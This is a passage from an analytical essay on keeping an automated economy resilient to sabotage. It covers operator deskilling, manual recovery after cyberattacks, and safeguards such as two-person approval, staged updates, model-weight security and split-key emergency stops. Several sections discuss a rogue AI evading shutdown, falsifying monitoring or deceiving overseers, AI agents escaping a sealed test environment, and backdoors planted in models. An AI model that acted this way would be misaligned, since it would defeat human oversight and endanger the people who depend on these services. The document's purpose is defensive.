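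Airline pilots are a good test of the first claim, because they use automation on nearly every flight but must be able to fly without it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

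The pilots could still handle the controls. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 per cent of cases with the autopilot, and in 15 per cent when they flew without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer. There were so few pilots that this difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. None of them ever practised navigating by radio beacons alone. When they had to, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases, and those errors averaged almost 4,700 feet.

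The pilots' minds wandered about 20 per cent of the time on autopilot and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without aids. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much they had forgotten. All 16 had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation.

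Other researchers found weaker handling skills. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly selected pilots and found that practice predicted precise handling better than total flying experience did.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The false speed readings lasted about a minute, but the crew raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and they never recognised what was wrong in the four minutes before impact. All 228 people on board died. Flying has still become much safer as cockpits have become more automated, so accidents can fall overall even as pilots lose skill. The loss of skill becomes dangerous when the automation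 stops, and an attack could stop it in many places at once.

### Doctors without the AI

Comparing the same people before and after they start using automation gives better evidence of skill loss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison from four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days.

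The 19 doctors were very experienced and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before they started using the AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the next three months, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who are used to the AI may become less focused and motivated when it is off.

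The fall in detection rates may have other explanations. The clinics did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. The patients may therefore have differed, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as they would have if those clinics had just had an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

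A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

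Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, people would perform worst just after the automation failed and then improve with practice. That delay would probably be manageable for a clinic, but not for a town with two days of water.

Neither study provides much evidence about people who never learned to work without AI, since even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies. But most people in a highly automated economy would never have learned to work without it, so Bainbridge's warning about later generations is the part of her argument that matters most here, though it has the least evidence.

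### Recoveries by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also overwrote the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations, so the distributors could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. The distributors' control centres were still not working normally two months later. Because crews could restore power without them, the outage lasted hours instead of months.

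The crews succeeded because they knew the network, the breakers had manual controls, and the attack affected only part of the country. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many grid control systems in the United States had no manual backup, so the same attack might have taken longer to undo there.

Maersk had a harder time after NotPetya spread through its network in 2017. Its ships could still sail, but many of its port terminals had lost the records of what was in the containers. Employees took bookings by phone and private e-mail and taped paper documents to containers, and most of the cargo kept moving during the ten days of repairs. But work stopped for days at Maersk's new terminal in Rotterdam, where driverless vehicles carry the containers.

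Maersk's improvised methods relied on other companies' phones and online services, which still worked. An attack on a cloud or AI supplier that all those companies shared might have left the staff with only paper. The Ukraine and Maersk cases therefore show what people can do when most of the economy around them is intact.

The aluminium company Norsk Hydro also relied on people who remembered the old methods. In 2019, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) hit its computers, and the company switched production lines to manual control. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to help in some plants. In another twenty years, there may be no retired workers who remember how to run the lines manually.

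More recent cases show how weak a manual fallback can be. In September 2025, ransomware disabled check-in software that several European airports shared. Staff in Brussels checked passengers in by hand, but this was so much slower that the airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures. Hospitals may have similar trouble. Team8 (2026), an investor in security companies, says hospitals can in theory return to manual processes, but it describes healthcare as "interdependence without practiced fallback".

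Manual operation has had mixed results at American waterworks hit by cyberattacks. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The authority disconnected the system and switched to manual operation, and the federal cyber security agency CISA reported no known risk to the town's drinking water. The attacks in Minnesota that the FBI warned of in July 2026 took at least one plant offline. Manual operation evidently did not keep every service running there, although staff may have shut the plant down deliberately while they checked it.

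### How long retraining takes

Suppose that a service needs 10,000 people to run it by hand and only 500 know how. Each of them can train five others in four weeks, and the newly trained can then become trainers. If T people know the work at the start and each trains k others per round, the number who know it after n rounds is

T(1 + k)ⁿ.

With T = 500 and k = 5, there are 3,000 trained people after four weeks and 18,000 after eight. The service is fully staffed after two rounds. A smaller group takes longer, though not in proportion to its size:

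| Trained people at the start | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30,000 | enough | enough |
| 500 | 3,000 | 18,000 | enough |
| 50 | 300 | 1,800 | 10,800 |
| 5 | 30 | 180 | 1,080 |

Even five people could train enough others to staff the service in 20 weeks, so the knowledge is hard to lose completely and permanent collapse is less likely. But stocks of water, hospital fuel and food usually last two weeks at most, so training would come too late even if half the necessary operators were available at the start. Only people who already know the work can help during the first four weeks.

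The example is also optimistic because it assumes that the 500 can teach while running the service, that they live near the places that need them, and that hungry trainees can travel to them. Four weeks might be enough to learn to open valves in the right order, but power station operators usually train for much longer.

### Why companies give up their fallback

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to object. In the paper's worst case, this loss of influence becomes permanent and may lead to human extinction.

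Competition might lead companies to give up their manual fallback, even without a saboteur. Companies that keep close human oversight would be slower and more expensive than competitors that delegate decisions to AI. AI can also work without rest, and employers do not have to pay it a minimum wage or social security contributions. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that boards and investors are already pressing infrastructure companies to adopt AI to cut costs and surpass competitors.

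Skills may disappear before machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to run the power grid in ten years has little reason to train as a grid operator, and a company with the same expectation has little reason to pay for training. The resulting shortage of operators makes automation more necessary. In the retraining example, the initial number would be below 500 even if nobody lost a job.

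The paper makes an argument about incentives but does not measure how strong they are. They are probably weaker for a water company, which usually has no competitor in its area. A regulator can order it to keep trained staff and let it add the cost to customers' bills.

Without such an order, a company may save money by dismissing them. Suppose keeping 500 people trained for manual work costs $30 million a year. The company expects a failure that requires them once in a hundred years, and without them it would lose its full value of $1 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it gains $20 million a year by dismissing them. But if the failure would cost society $10 billion, society's expected loss is $100 million a year, and the staff are worth more than three times what they cost.

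Some new equipment has no manual controls. In the San Francisco blackout, people could move stalled Waymo cars because the cars had steering wheels. The driverless taxis made by Zoox, an Amazon company, have no steering wheel or pedals. Designers of an unstaffed factory can similarly save money by leaving out control panels and walkways. Training does not solve this problem, because even a skilled operator needs controls and a way to reach them.

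### Replacement machines and faster repair

People may not have to take over if other machines can. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years to develop, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and quickly retrain it. If 10,000 AI operators failed, the company might replace them the same afternoon with copies of another model instead of waiting eight weeks for people.

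This is the best argument against relying too much on human labour, but it holds only if the replacement does not share the fault, someone has already connected and tested it, and the equipment still accepts commands. In Ukraine the equipment did not, so a new control program would have been useless until somebody replaced the damaged devices. If the cause is unknown, the owners may not know which models are safe to install.

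Automation may also speed up repair. McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* describes a goal of "zero-touch recovery", in which systems fix common failures themselves and people step in only for new ones. This would give the few remaining experts more time for difficult faults. But an attack is likely to be one of those faults. Experts who no longer deal with ordinary failures will have had less practice, so Bainbridge's second claim would apply to them too.

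AI could help most by teaching. If an assistant on a tablet cut each round of training from four weeks to four days, the 500 could staff the whole service in eight days. That is still too slow for water but fast enough for many food supplies. The assistant would have to work without the internet and come from a source the attack had not affected.

Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy warned in the trade magazine POWER in 2026 that AI can find and exploit weaknesses within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. Siemens Energy sells products to these companies. His comparison also overstates the danger to life, because workers can restore a service long before its computers are recovered, as they did in Ukraine. This is possible only where people can run the service without those computers.

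### Keeping a manual fallback

Preparation can start with deciding how little of a service is enough. PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, recommended in 2024 that the government set "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. Such a target can make the task much smaller. Aid agencies estimate that people need between 7.5 and 15 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and basic hygiene, while a typical European uses about 150. If 500 of 10,000 operators could deliver a twentieth of the normal supply, everyone would get 7.5 litres. To do this, they would have to keep a few treatment plants going and have people collect water from tankers and standpipes, because running the whole pipe network at a twentieth of its pressure would not work.

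#### Drills and skill reserves

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched to manual control on night shifts unless a manager was present. If manual control was impossible, she recommended practising on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but it can't train fast, precise reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise solving unfamiliar problems.

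Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off the alerts that airlines use to monitor them. Employers that want staff to practise during real work therefore have to tolerate some imperfect performance. They also have to choose safe times, because the practice could cause an accident.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that small utilities hold a "Day Without Internet", when staff run the service by hand. This would show which jobs nobody can do any more and which valves have rusted shut. A single day would miss problems that appear later, such as exhausted staff or missed deliveries.

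*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes letting AI act alone where people are too slow, as in balancing a power grid within milliseconds. People would have to approve each important step in restoring a service, and they would be in command during a crisis. The paper calls for substantial investment in simulation, exercises and operators' experience to make this work. Without that experience, the person giving approval could do little more than accept whatever the AI proposed.

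A reserve of former operators would cost much less than full-time staff. If 500 people each practised for eight days a year at $300 a day, they would be paid $1.2 million in total, compared with $30 million in the earlier example. Eight days may be too few to maintain the mental skills that the 747 pilots had trouble with. Casner and colleagues note that pilots lose the right to fly on instruments if they go more than six months without flying, so the reserve would probably need to spread its practice over the year.

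There is little evidence on which kind of practice works best for people who use AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there was no established solution to deskilling.

#### Equipment and offline copies

Manual controls are cheapest when engineers include them from the start. Pendleton and colleagues warn that changes to infrastructure may become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into it. After the attack in Ukraine, the US Congress set up a pilot programme to study whether simpler devices, including manual ones, could protect the most important parts of the grid.

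Some functions, like balancing a grid or coordinating a million solar inverters, are too fast for anyone to do by hand. The fallback has to be a simpler machine, such as a relay with fixed wiring that cuts off a generator at a set frequency and accepts no updates. Bainbridge's rule for failures that happen within seconds was that engineers should not build the plant if they can't make the automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

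Offline copies of software let people rebuild what an attacker has erased. One copy of Maersk's login records survived only because of a power cut, but any company could deliberately keep such a copy on a few disks in a safe. Simonovich also recommends routinely saving system settings that are known to be safe. At least one copy has to predate the sabotage, because a copy made after a saboteur planted a backdoor would restore the backdoor too. Staff also need printed instructions and telephone numbers, because they may have no working computer.

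#### Stockpiles

Stockpiles increase S, which gives people more time for everything else. Switzerland requires companies to store three to four months' supply of staple foods, along with fuel and medicines. The system costs each resident roughly 12 to 15 francs a year. With these stocks, the eight weeks in the retraining example would be short enough for a food industry, if people could distribute the stored food in the meantime.

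Water is harder to store. At three litres a day, one person needs 168 litres of drinking water for eight weeks, and a city of a million people would need 168,000 tonnes. Few households have room for a large barrel per person. A country could therefore rely on stockpiles and retraining for much of its food supply, but it would need enough practised people to start running its waterworks by hand within a day or two.

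## Limits on what one person can change

Trained operators and full warehouses help after an attack has succeeded. Other safeguards are meant to keep one person's change from getting into a system, spreading or doing physical harm. Most are older than AI, and engineers have learned from long use how they fail.

### Approval by two people

A two-person rule requires a second person's consent for a dangerous action. It limits access, because a saboteur with a valid password still can't act alone. It also restores a safeguard that automation can remove, which is the need for help from people who might refuse.

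Two American missile officers must turn their launch keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another launch centre normally has to do the same. No American crew has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authority, though vetting and coded locks are also part of the reason. This two-person rule covers only the people who carry out a launch order, and the president can give that order without anyone's agreement.

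Checks by several people can also fail through habit. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber by mistake. Several people in turn skipped the inspection that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

Suppose that 1,000 employees can each send a change to a fleet of machines, and that one person in 100,000 is willing to sabotage it. The chance that the company employs such a person is about 1 in 100. If sabotage takes two willing people, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and the chance that at least one pair is willing is about 1 in 20,000. Requiring a second employee to approve each change achieves little of this reduction if approvers don't check the changes. In the study of 802 developers, only 21 per cent of changes drew a written comment from a person. If those reviews caught every sabotage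 attempt and the others caught none, the risk would fall only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 127.

The two approvals must also come from two people. The accounts that pressed XZ Utils' maintainer to accept Jia Tan's help may all have belonged to one person. Likewise, an employee who controls an AI reviewer can give both approvals.

After the Germanwings crash in March 2015, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit or take equivalent measures. A cabin crew member could stand in for a pilot who left. Many pilots disliked the rule. EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) covers nearly 3,800 replies, 86 per cent of them from individual pilots. The agency drew a more balanced sample of 268 respondents, of whom 165 considered the measures ineffective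 or inappropriate and 81 approved of them. The most common complaint was that the rule harmed security. Other complaints included distraction and extra work for cabin crew. In July 2016 EASA left the decision to the airlines.

Ten years later, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (May 2026) again recommended having two people in the cockpit, though it did not require this. Experience with the rule had not revealed new dangers greater than the danger of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. That experience came from the United States, China and Japan, where the rule is mandatory, and from European airlines that had adopted it voluntarily. EASA was mainly worried about pilots falling ill while alone.

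The second person in the cockpit is only there to open the door, avoid distracting the pilot and raise the alarm. A second person might have let the Germanwings captain back in, but a flight attendant might not be able to stop a determined pilot in time. The two-person recommendation does not apply to flights with fewer than two cabin crew. Such a rule needs a second person nearby, and a highly automated economy would have few people to spare.

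### Staged updates with automatic reversal

Staged updates limit how many machines one change can reach before anybody notices a problem. The supplier sends the update to a small group of machines first and watches them. If they fail, the system stops the release and restores the previous version.

Before the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike released some of its updates in stages. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that new versions of the Falcon program went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone. The faulty file that caused the outage belonged to a category of updates that skipped these stages.

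CrowdStrike now releases those files in stages too, as it promised in its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024). SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes* reports that a CrowdStrike vice president told Congress the company can also reverse a release. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that Falcon can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, so that a machine can recover without a technician. Customers can put critical machines on a slower schedule or hold them at a chosen version. These are the company's own descriptions, and they concern accidents.

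If the faulty file had gone first to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and the company had noticed the crashes there, technicians would have had 85,000 machines to repair. At fifteen minutes each, the repairs would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million.

Staging works less well against sabotage, because a saboteur can make the change look harmless at first. If a fraction f of machines would show the fault during the trial, and the first group has m machines, the chance of seeing it at least once is

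1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

In a group of 1,000 machines, a fault that shows on one machine in 100 will almost certainly appear. A fault that shows on one in 100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of appearing. If the saboteur has set the fault to start on a date after the last stage, no machine will show it during the stages, however large the group. Testers can set some clocks forward to look for such faults, but the saboteur could use a trigger other than a date.

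A machine can undo a bad update only if it still works well enough to return to the old version. Many Android phones keep two copies of the operating system and restart from the old one if the new one fails. That would not help if the update had damaged the hardware or erased both copies.

Suppliers also keep a fast route for urgent security fixes. A saboteur would choose that route, so a second person's approval matters most there.

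### Different programs and suppliers

If ten companies each supply the software for a tenth of a fleet, a person who corrupts one company's software reaches only a tenth of the machines. Alternatively, each machine can run several programs that do the same job and act on the output most of them agree on. Engineers have discussed this second method, called N-version programming, since 1978. It assumes that programs written by different people will rarely fail on the same input.

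Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities separately wrote a program from the same specification. The program was the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program they had already tested extensively.

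Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1 per cent of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California also failed in every one of those cases.

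About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Some students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. The programs shared faults because the students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because of the specification.

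In the published figures, one program failed in about 700 cases in a million on average. With a vote among three of the 27 programs, picked at random, at least two would have failed together in about 37 cases in a million, making the system about 19 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about one case in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times.

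Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Their programs had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail. If a failure happens once in a billion hours, testers running one machine would have to wait more than 100,000 years to see it.

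This evidence concerns accidental mistakes. A saboteur who alters one of three programs leaves the other two intact, so diversity may protect better against one person than the experiment suggests, as long as nobody can change more than one program. The weak points are whatever the programs share, such as the compiler, the specification or the device that counts the votes.

The saboteur may also not need to corrupt a majority of the programs. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that were controlled by two programs and turned red whenever the two disagreed. Someone who corrupted only one program could have stopped the traffic but could not have made two trains collide.

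Three versions of a program cost about three times as much to write as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again because AI has made programs so much cheaper. But if one AI model writes all three versions, it may give them the same backdoor. Using models from three companies would make it much harder to get the same backdoor into every version.

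### Physical interlocks and separate networks

An interlock physically prevents a machine from entering a dangerous state. For example, a relief valve opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high, regardless of what the control software does. An interlock can therefore protect people even after a saboteur has taken full control of the software.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided with hardware. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. An earlier model had some of the same software faults, but its hardware cut the beam before they could hurt anyone.

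Modern safety systems are often computers, so an attacker may be able to reprogram them. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block new software, but someone had left the switches in the programming position. The attackers made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down safely.

Sharma and Pursiainen report that the EU's AI Act requires, where relevant, built-in limits that a high-risk AI system cannot override. Technical guidance from the standards body ISO also covers non-AI safety devices around AI-controlled equipment. Such safeguards suit machines whose dangerous states are few and easy to measure. A driverless lorry is harder to make safe this way, because a speed limit low enough to make it harmless in a crowd would make it too slow for motorways.

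An interlock can stop a pump from bursting the pipes but can't make it deliver water, and a long stoppage can kill too.

Separating networks keeps a change in one system from reaching another. The strictest version has no connection between them. A less strict version uses a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so a power station can send out readings but cannot receive commands through it.

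Isolating a system from outside networks delays attackers more than it stops them. Stuxnet probably reached Iran's centrifuges on removable drives. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face also started from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Even a plant with no outside connection needs updates, so an employee may carry in the same corrupted file that everyone else downloaded a few weeks earlier. The delay helps if the sabotage has already become apparent elsewhere.

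The separated system may also depend on the other one even when no cable connects them. In 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the company shut down its pipeline for several days as a precaution.

### Protecting model weights and training

Security that stops a thief from copying a model's weights may not stop an insider from planting a backdoor in them.

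An insider who copies a model's weights is easier to detect than one who changes a few lines of training code, because the copier has to move a large amount of data out of the company. If a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, a copy takes up a terabyte. Sending it out takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, but more than 11 days if the company limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second.

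The main defence against tampering is to have two people approve every change to the training data, the code and the model's standing instructions, and to keep a record that administrators cannot erase. The company can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, which changes if anyone alters even one number, and set its machines to load only weights with a matching fingerprint. This catches later changes but not a backdoor added before the company took the fingerprint.

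In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House to invest in safeguards against insiders to protect unpublished model weights. The following year, the research institute RAND set out five levels of security for weights. The third should withstand criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth should withstand the most capable states. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends stricter security for models that could automate AI research than for models that could help with cyberattacks.

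In May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time, including a limit on outgoing traffic and a rule that no one acting alone could get access to the weights. But in the same month it revised its policy so that this level of security did not have to withstand "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. The single-actor claim is about these employees. The controls may still stop some of them, but Anthropic had not promised that they would.

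These commitments are voluntary, and the companies largely judge their own compliance. The commitments also focus more on theft than on sabotage, so a company could meet a strict standard for keeping its model weights secret and still let one engineer change what the next model learns.

### The emergency stop

An emergency stop, like a stock market's circuit breaker, halts machines without anyone first having to work out what has gone wrong, which shortens D in the timing condition. Refineries and chemical plants have used automatic emergency stops for decades (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, *AI Kill Switches*, 2026).

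Some American politicians now want something similar for AI. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill in September. Any law would probably take months, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

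Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a simple off switch is enough only if people recognise the danger in time, can reach the components involved and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. The effects may also continue after the source is stopped. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an AI agent that sends a payment instruction to another system, which may carry it out after the agent has stopped. It cites British government guidance that an emergency control may have to cut an agent's network connections as well as end its program.

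A released AI is hard to reach. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe six escalating steps:

1. The developer or operator detects the problem.
2. They cancel the AI's credentials and disconnect it from the network.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. Authorities make internet companies cut its connections.
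6. Authorities cut its electricity.

The AI may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or run copies on other people's computers. Cutting the power, the last step, may also fail, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. Their analysis excludes misuse by a human operator, because officials can order that operator to act. The owner of a sabotaged fleet also usually knows where the machines are and wants to stop them.

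The greater difficulty with a fleet is that people need it, so a more effective emergency stop is also more useful to a saboteur. Someone who can halt every driverless lorry in a country can stop its food deliveries without breaking into anything or writing any code.

#### Splitting the authority

One answer is to divide the authority among n keyholders and require any k of them to agree. Suppose that each keyholder independently has a probability m of wanting to misuse the stop. The probability that at least k of them do is

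the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The stop fails in a real emergency if more than n − k keyholders refuse or can't be reached, and the same formula gives that probability.

If each keyholder has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the stop, and a 10 per cent chance of not responding when needed, the results are:

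| Who must agree | Chance that enough people would halt a healthy fleet | Chance that a corrupted fleet keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 5% | 0.001% |
| Any two of five | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| All five | one in ten billion | 41% |

Requiring any three of five keyholders to agree before stopping a fleet is better than relying on a single keyholder, both for stopping a corrupted fleet and for avoiding mistaken stops. Requiring only two of the five may be better still if a corrupted fleet would kill people quickly and a mistaken stop would only delay deliveries.

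To enforce the rule, each machine could have a stop circuit that responds only to an order with three valid digital signatures. The circuit has to be separate from the software that the supplier updates, or a saboteur would disable it first. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has a similar safeguard for a master key: at least three of seven trusted volunteers have to come to a secure site before anyone can use it. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed a session by a few days. That did no harm, but a delay that long would make an emergency stop useless.

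The figures in the table hold only if keyholders act independently. Five employees of one company may all obey the same manager, and five officials may all rely on the same monitoring display. Colgan and colleagues warn that a hostile AI could falsify the monitoring or deceive the people who would order a shutdown. A human saboteur could instead fake signs of an attack so that three honest keyholders halt a healthy fleet. Keyholders therefore need their own evidence, even if it is only a phone call to someone standing beside the machines.

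#### Who should hold the keys

The operator of a fleet will probably notice trouble first but loses money whenever it stops. The supplier can reach every customer's machines, so its own employees are a danger. A government has no sales to lose but may act slowly or use a shutdown against its opponents. If there were five keys, the operator, the supplier, a public authority, an independent engineer and someone who speaks for the people who depend on the service could hold one each, so that no organisation would have three.

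Anyone on the spot should be able to halt a single machine, because a worker caught in it can't wait for three signatures. Halting a town's fleet might require two keyholders, and halting the country's might require three. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise point out that a broader intervention may cause more collateral damage, and advise looking for the least disruptive one that would halt the incident.

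A country could do without a national switch where plants have local staff. A central office would send a warning to each plant, and the staff there would decide whether to stop. One person could then halt only one plant, though a convincing false warning might still halt many. Local decisions also take longer.

A time limit would make a mistaken stop less harmful. For example, two keyholders could halt the lorries for six hours, which would empty few shops, and a longer stop would need a third keyholder. Time limits do not suit a power grid, so its machines would have to fall back on simple fixed controls instead of switching off. A corrupted fleet must not restart by itself when a time limit runs out. It could resume on the last software version known to be safe, under the same fixed limits, until engineers had checked the new one.

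### Comparing the safeguards

The costs in this table are rough judgements:

| Safeguard | Link it breaks | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Access | Low to moderate; needs spare staff | The second person approves without looking |
| Staged updates | Reach of one change | Low; delays urgent fixes | The harm stays hidden until the last stage |
| Different programs and suppliers | Reach of one change | High | The programs share a hidden component |
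| Physical interlocks | Services turning harmful | Low in new machines, high in old ones | They can't keep a service running |
| Separate networks | Reach of one change | Moderate; hinders remote repair | People carry updates and drives across |
| Weight and training security | Access | High; slows research | Trusted insiders |
| Emergency stop with split keys | Noticing and halting in time | Low to build, high to use | False alarms; keyholders who don't respond |

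A saboteur might have to get past several of these. But one administrator may run the approval system, decide how updates are rolled out in stages, and manage the connections between networks, and would then already be past three of the barriers. A company with a thousand engineers can easily divide these jobs among different people, but this is much harder for a company that has automated so much that it has only three.

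## Surveillance, dispersed control and regulation

A company may decide that safeguards against a change made by one person cost too much, but its customers and neighbours then share the danger. Governments therefore have to decide what to require of everyone. They could watch people closely enough to stop a saboteur before the attack, but this gives whoever does the watching a great deal of power over everyone else. To try to avoid that, they could instead spread control among many people and strengthen society's defences so that an attack does less damage.

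### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. If anyone could easily cause mass destruction, as in his "easy nukes" example, secrecy would fail, and governments could not restrict materials that were everywhere. Punishment would not deter the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. The remaining option is to stop them while they prepare, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.

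Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks the savings from reducing ordinary crime might exceed that cost.

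He also argues for much stronger global governance. If one person could kill billions from anywhere, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others, so somebody would need the power to make it do so.

Governments might not be able to wait for proof of the danger, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a new method of mass destruction could spread in days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could turn on. As a partial protection, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates.

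Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build it, or judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. He says almost nothing about the harms because he considers them well known. He suggests that governments might start with partial measures, such as background checks on people who work in certain laboratories and better systems for whistleblowers.

His argument fits sabotage less well than bomb-making. He notes that preventive policing depends on whether officers can distinguish preparations for an attack from behaviour they want to allow. Very few people assemble a bomb at home, so doing it stands out, but an engineer who sabotages a fleet of lorries edits code at a desk, which is ordinary work. The tag would record every keystroke, but somebody would still have to recognise the change as harmful, which code reviewers already find difficult. Surveillance would work better against someone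 like Boden, who drove around for weeks with stolen radio equipment.

### Searching for very rare people

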